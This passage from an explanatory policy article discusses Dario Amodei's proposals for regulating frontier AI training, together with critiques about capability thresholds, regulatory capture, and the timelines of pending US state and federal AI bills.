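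Approval before release also comes after the decision at issue here, whether to start training. The Hugging Face breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. As written, the act might not have covered the breach that prompted it. The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside companies to test models before even internal use, and it would let a federal agency limit how fast capabilities grow.

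Under Amodei's plan, regulators could block a model's training as well as its release, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds that no model could pass without matching improvements in safety. Amodei doesn't propose values for these thresholds. He prefers them to limits on computing power, but a regulator can measure a model's capabilities only once it exists. Before training starts, the regulator can check how much computing power the developer plans to use but has to forecast the model's capabilities. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that the FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold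 that is easy to check but a poor measure of how dangerous a model will be.

The plan would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. The faster AI research becomes, the larger the proportional delay. If a new generation takes six months to build, a 90-day wait adds at most 50% to that time. If AI shortens the work to one month, the same wait could extend it to four, which would still permit three generations a year. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI objects that nothing in the plan would prevent progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Strict capability thresholds could prevent that, so the missing threshold values are important.

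### Regulatory capture

Critics with opposite aims say Amodei's plan would serve the companies it is meant to regulate. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that large firms with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers. He adds that Amodei writes pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. The plan would apply only to frontier companies, so small ones would be exempt at first, but a startup that grew large enough would have to follow rules its established rivals had helped design.

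Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear that the rules would be too weak. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one at a time could lead to "a sort of safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which companies carry on with official approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place.

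A company's interest in a rule is a reason to look at what the company does, though it doesn't show that the rule is bad. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but objects that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only to prevent imminent catastrophic harm. The bill would have required the government to prove the danger, whereas Amodei's proposals would require companies to assess it. Independent testing and public thresholds would make regulatory capture harder, and Amodei's plan includes the testing.

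### How soon the rules could apply

For now, most binding American AI rules come from the states. According to Tam's *United States*, California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Under these laws, companies must disclose what they are doing but don't need permission to train a model.

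Federal policy relies mainly on an accord that the leading companies signed with President Trump in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and notes that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Democrats will control Congress from January, but AP expects them to have difficulty regulating AI. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt development, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow 32-fold in those 18 months.
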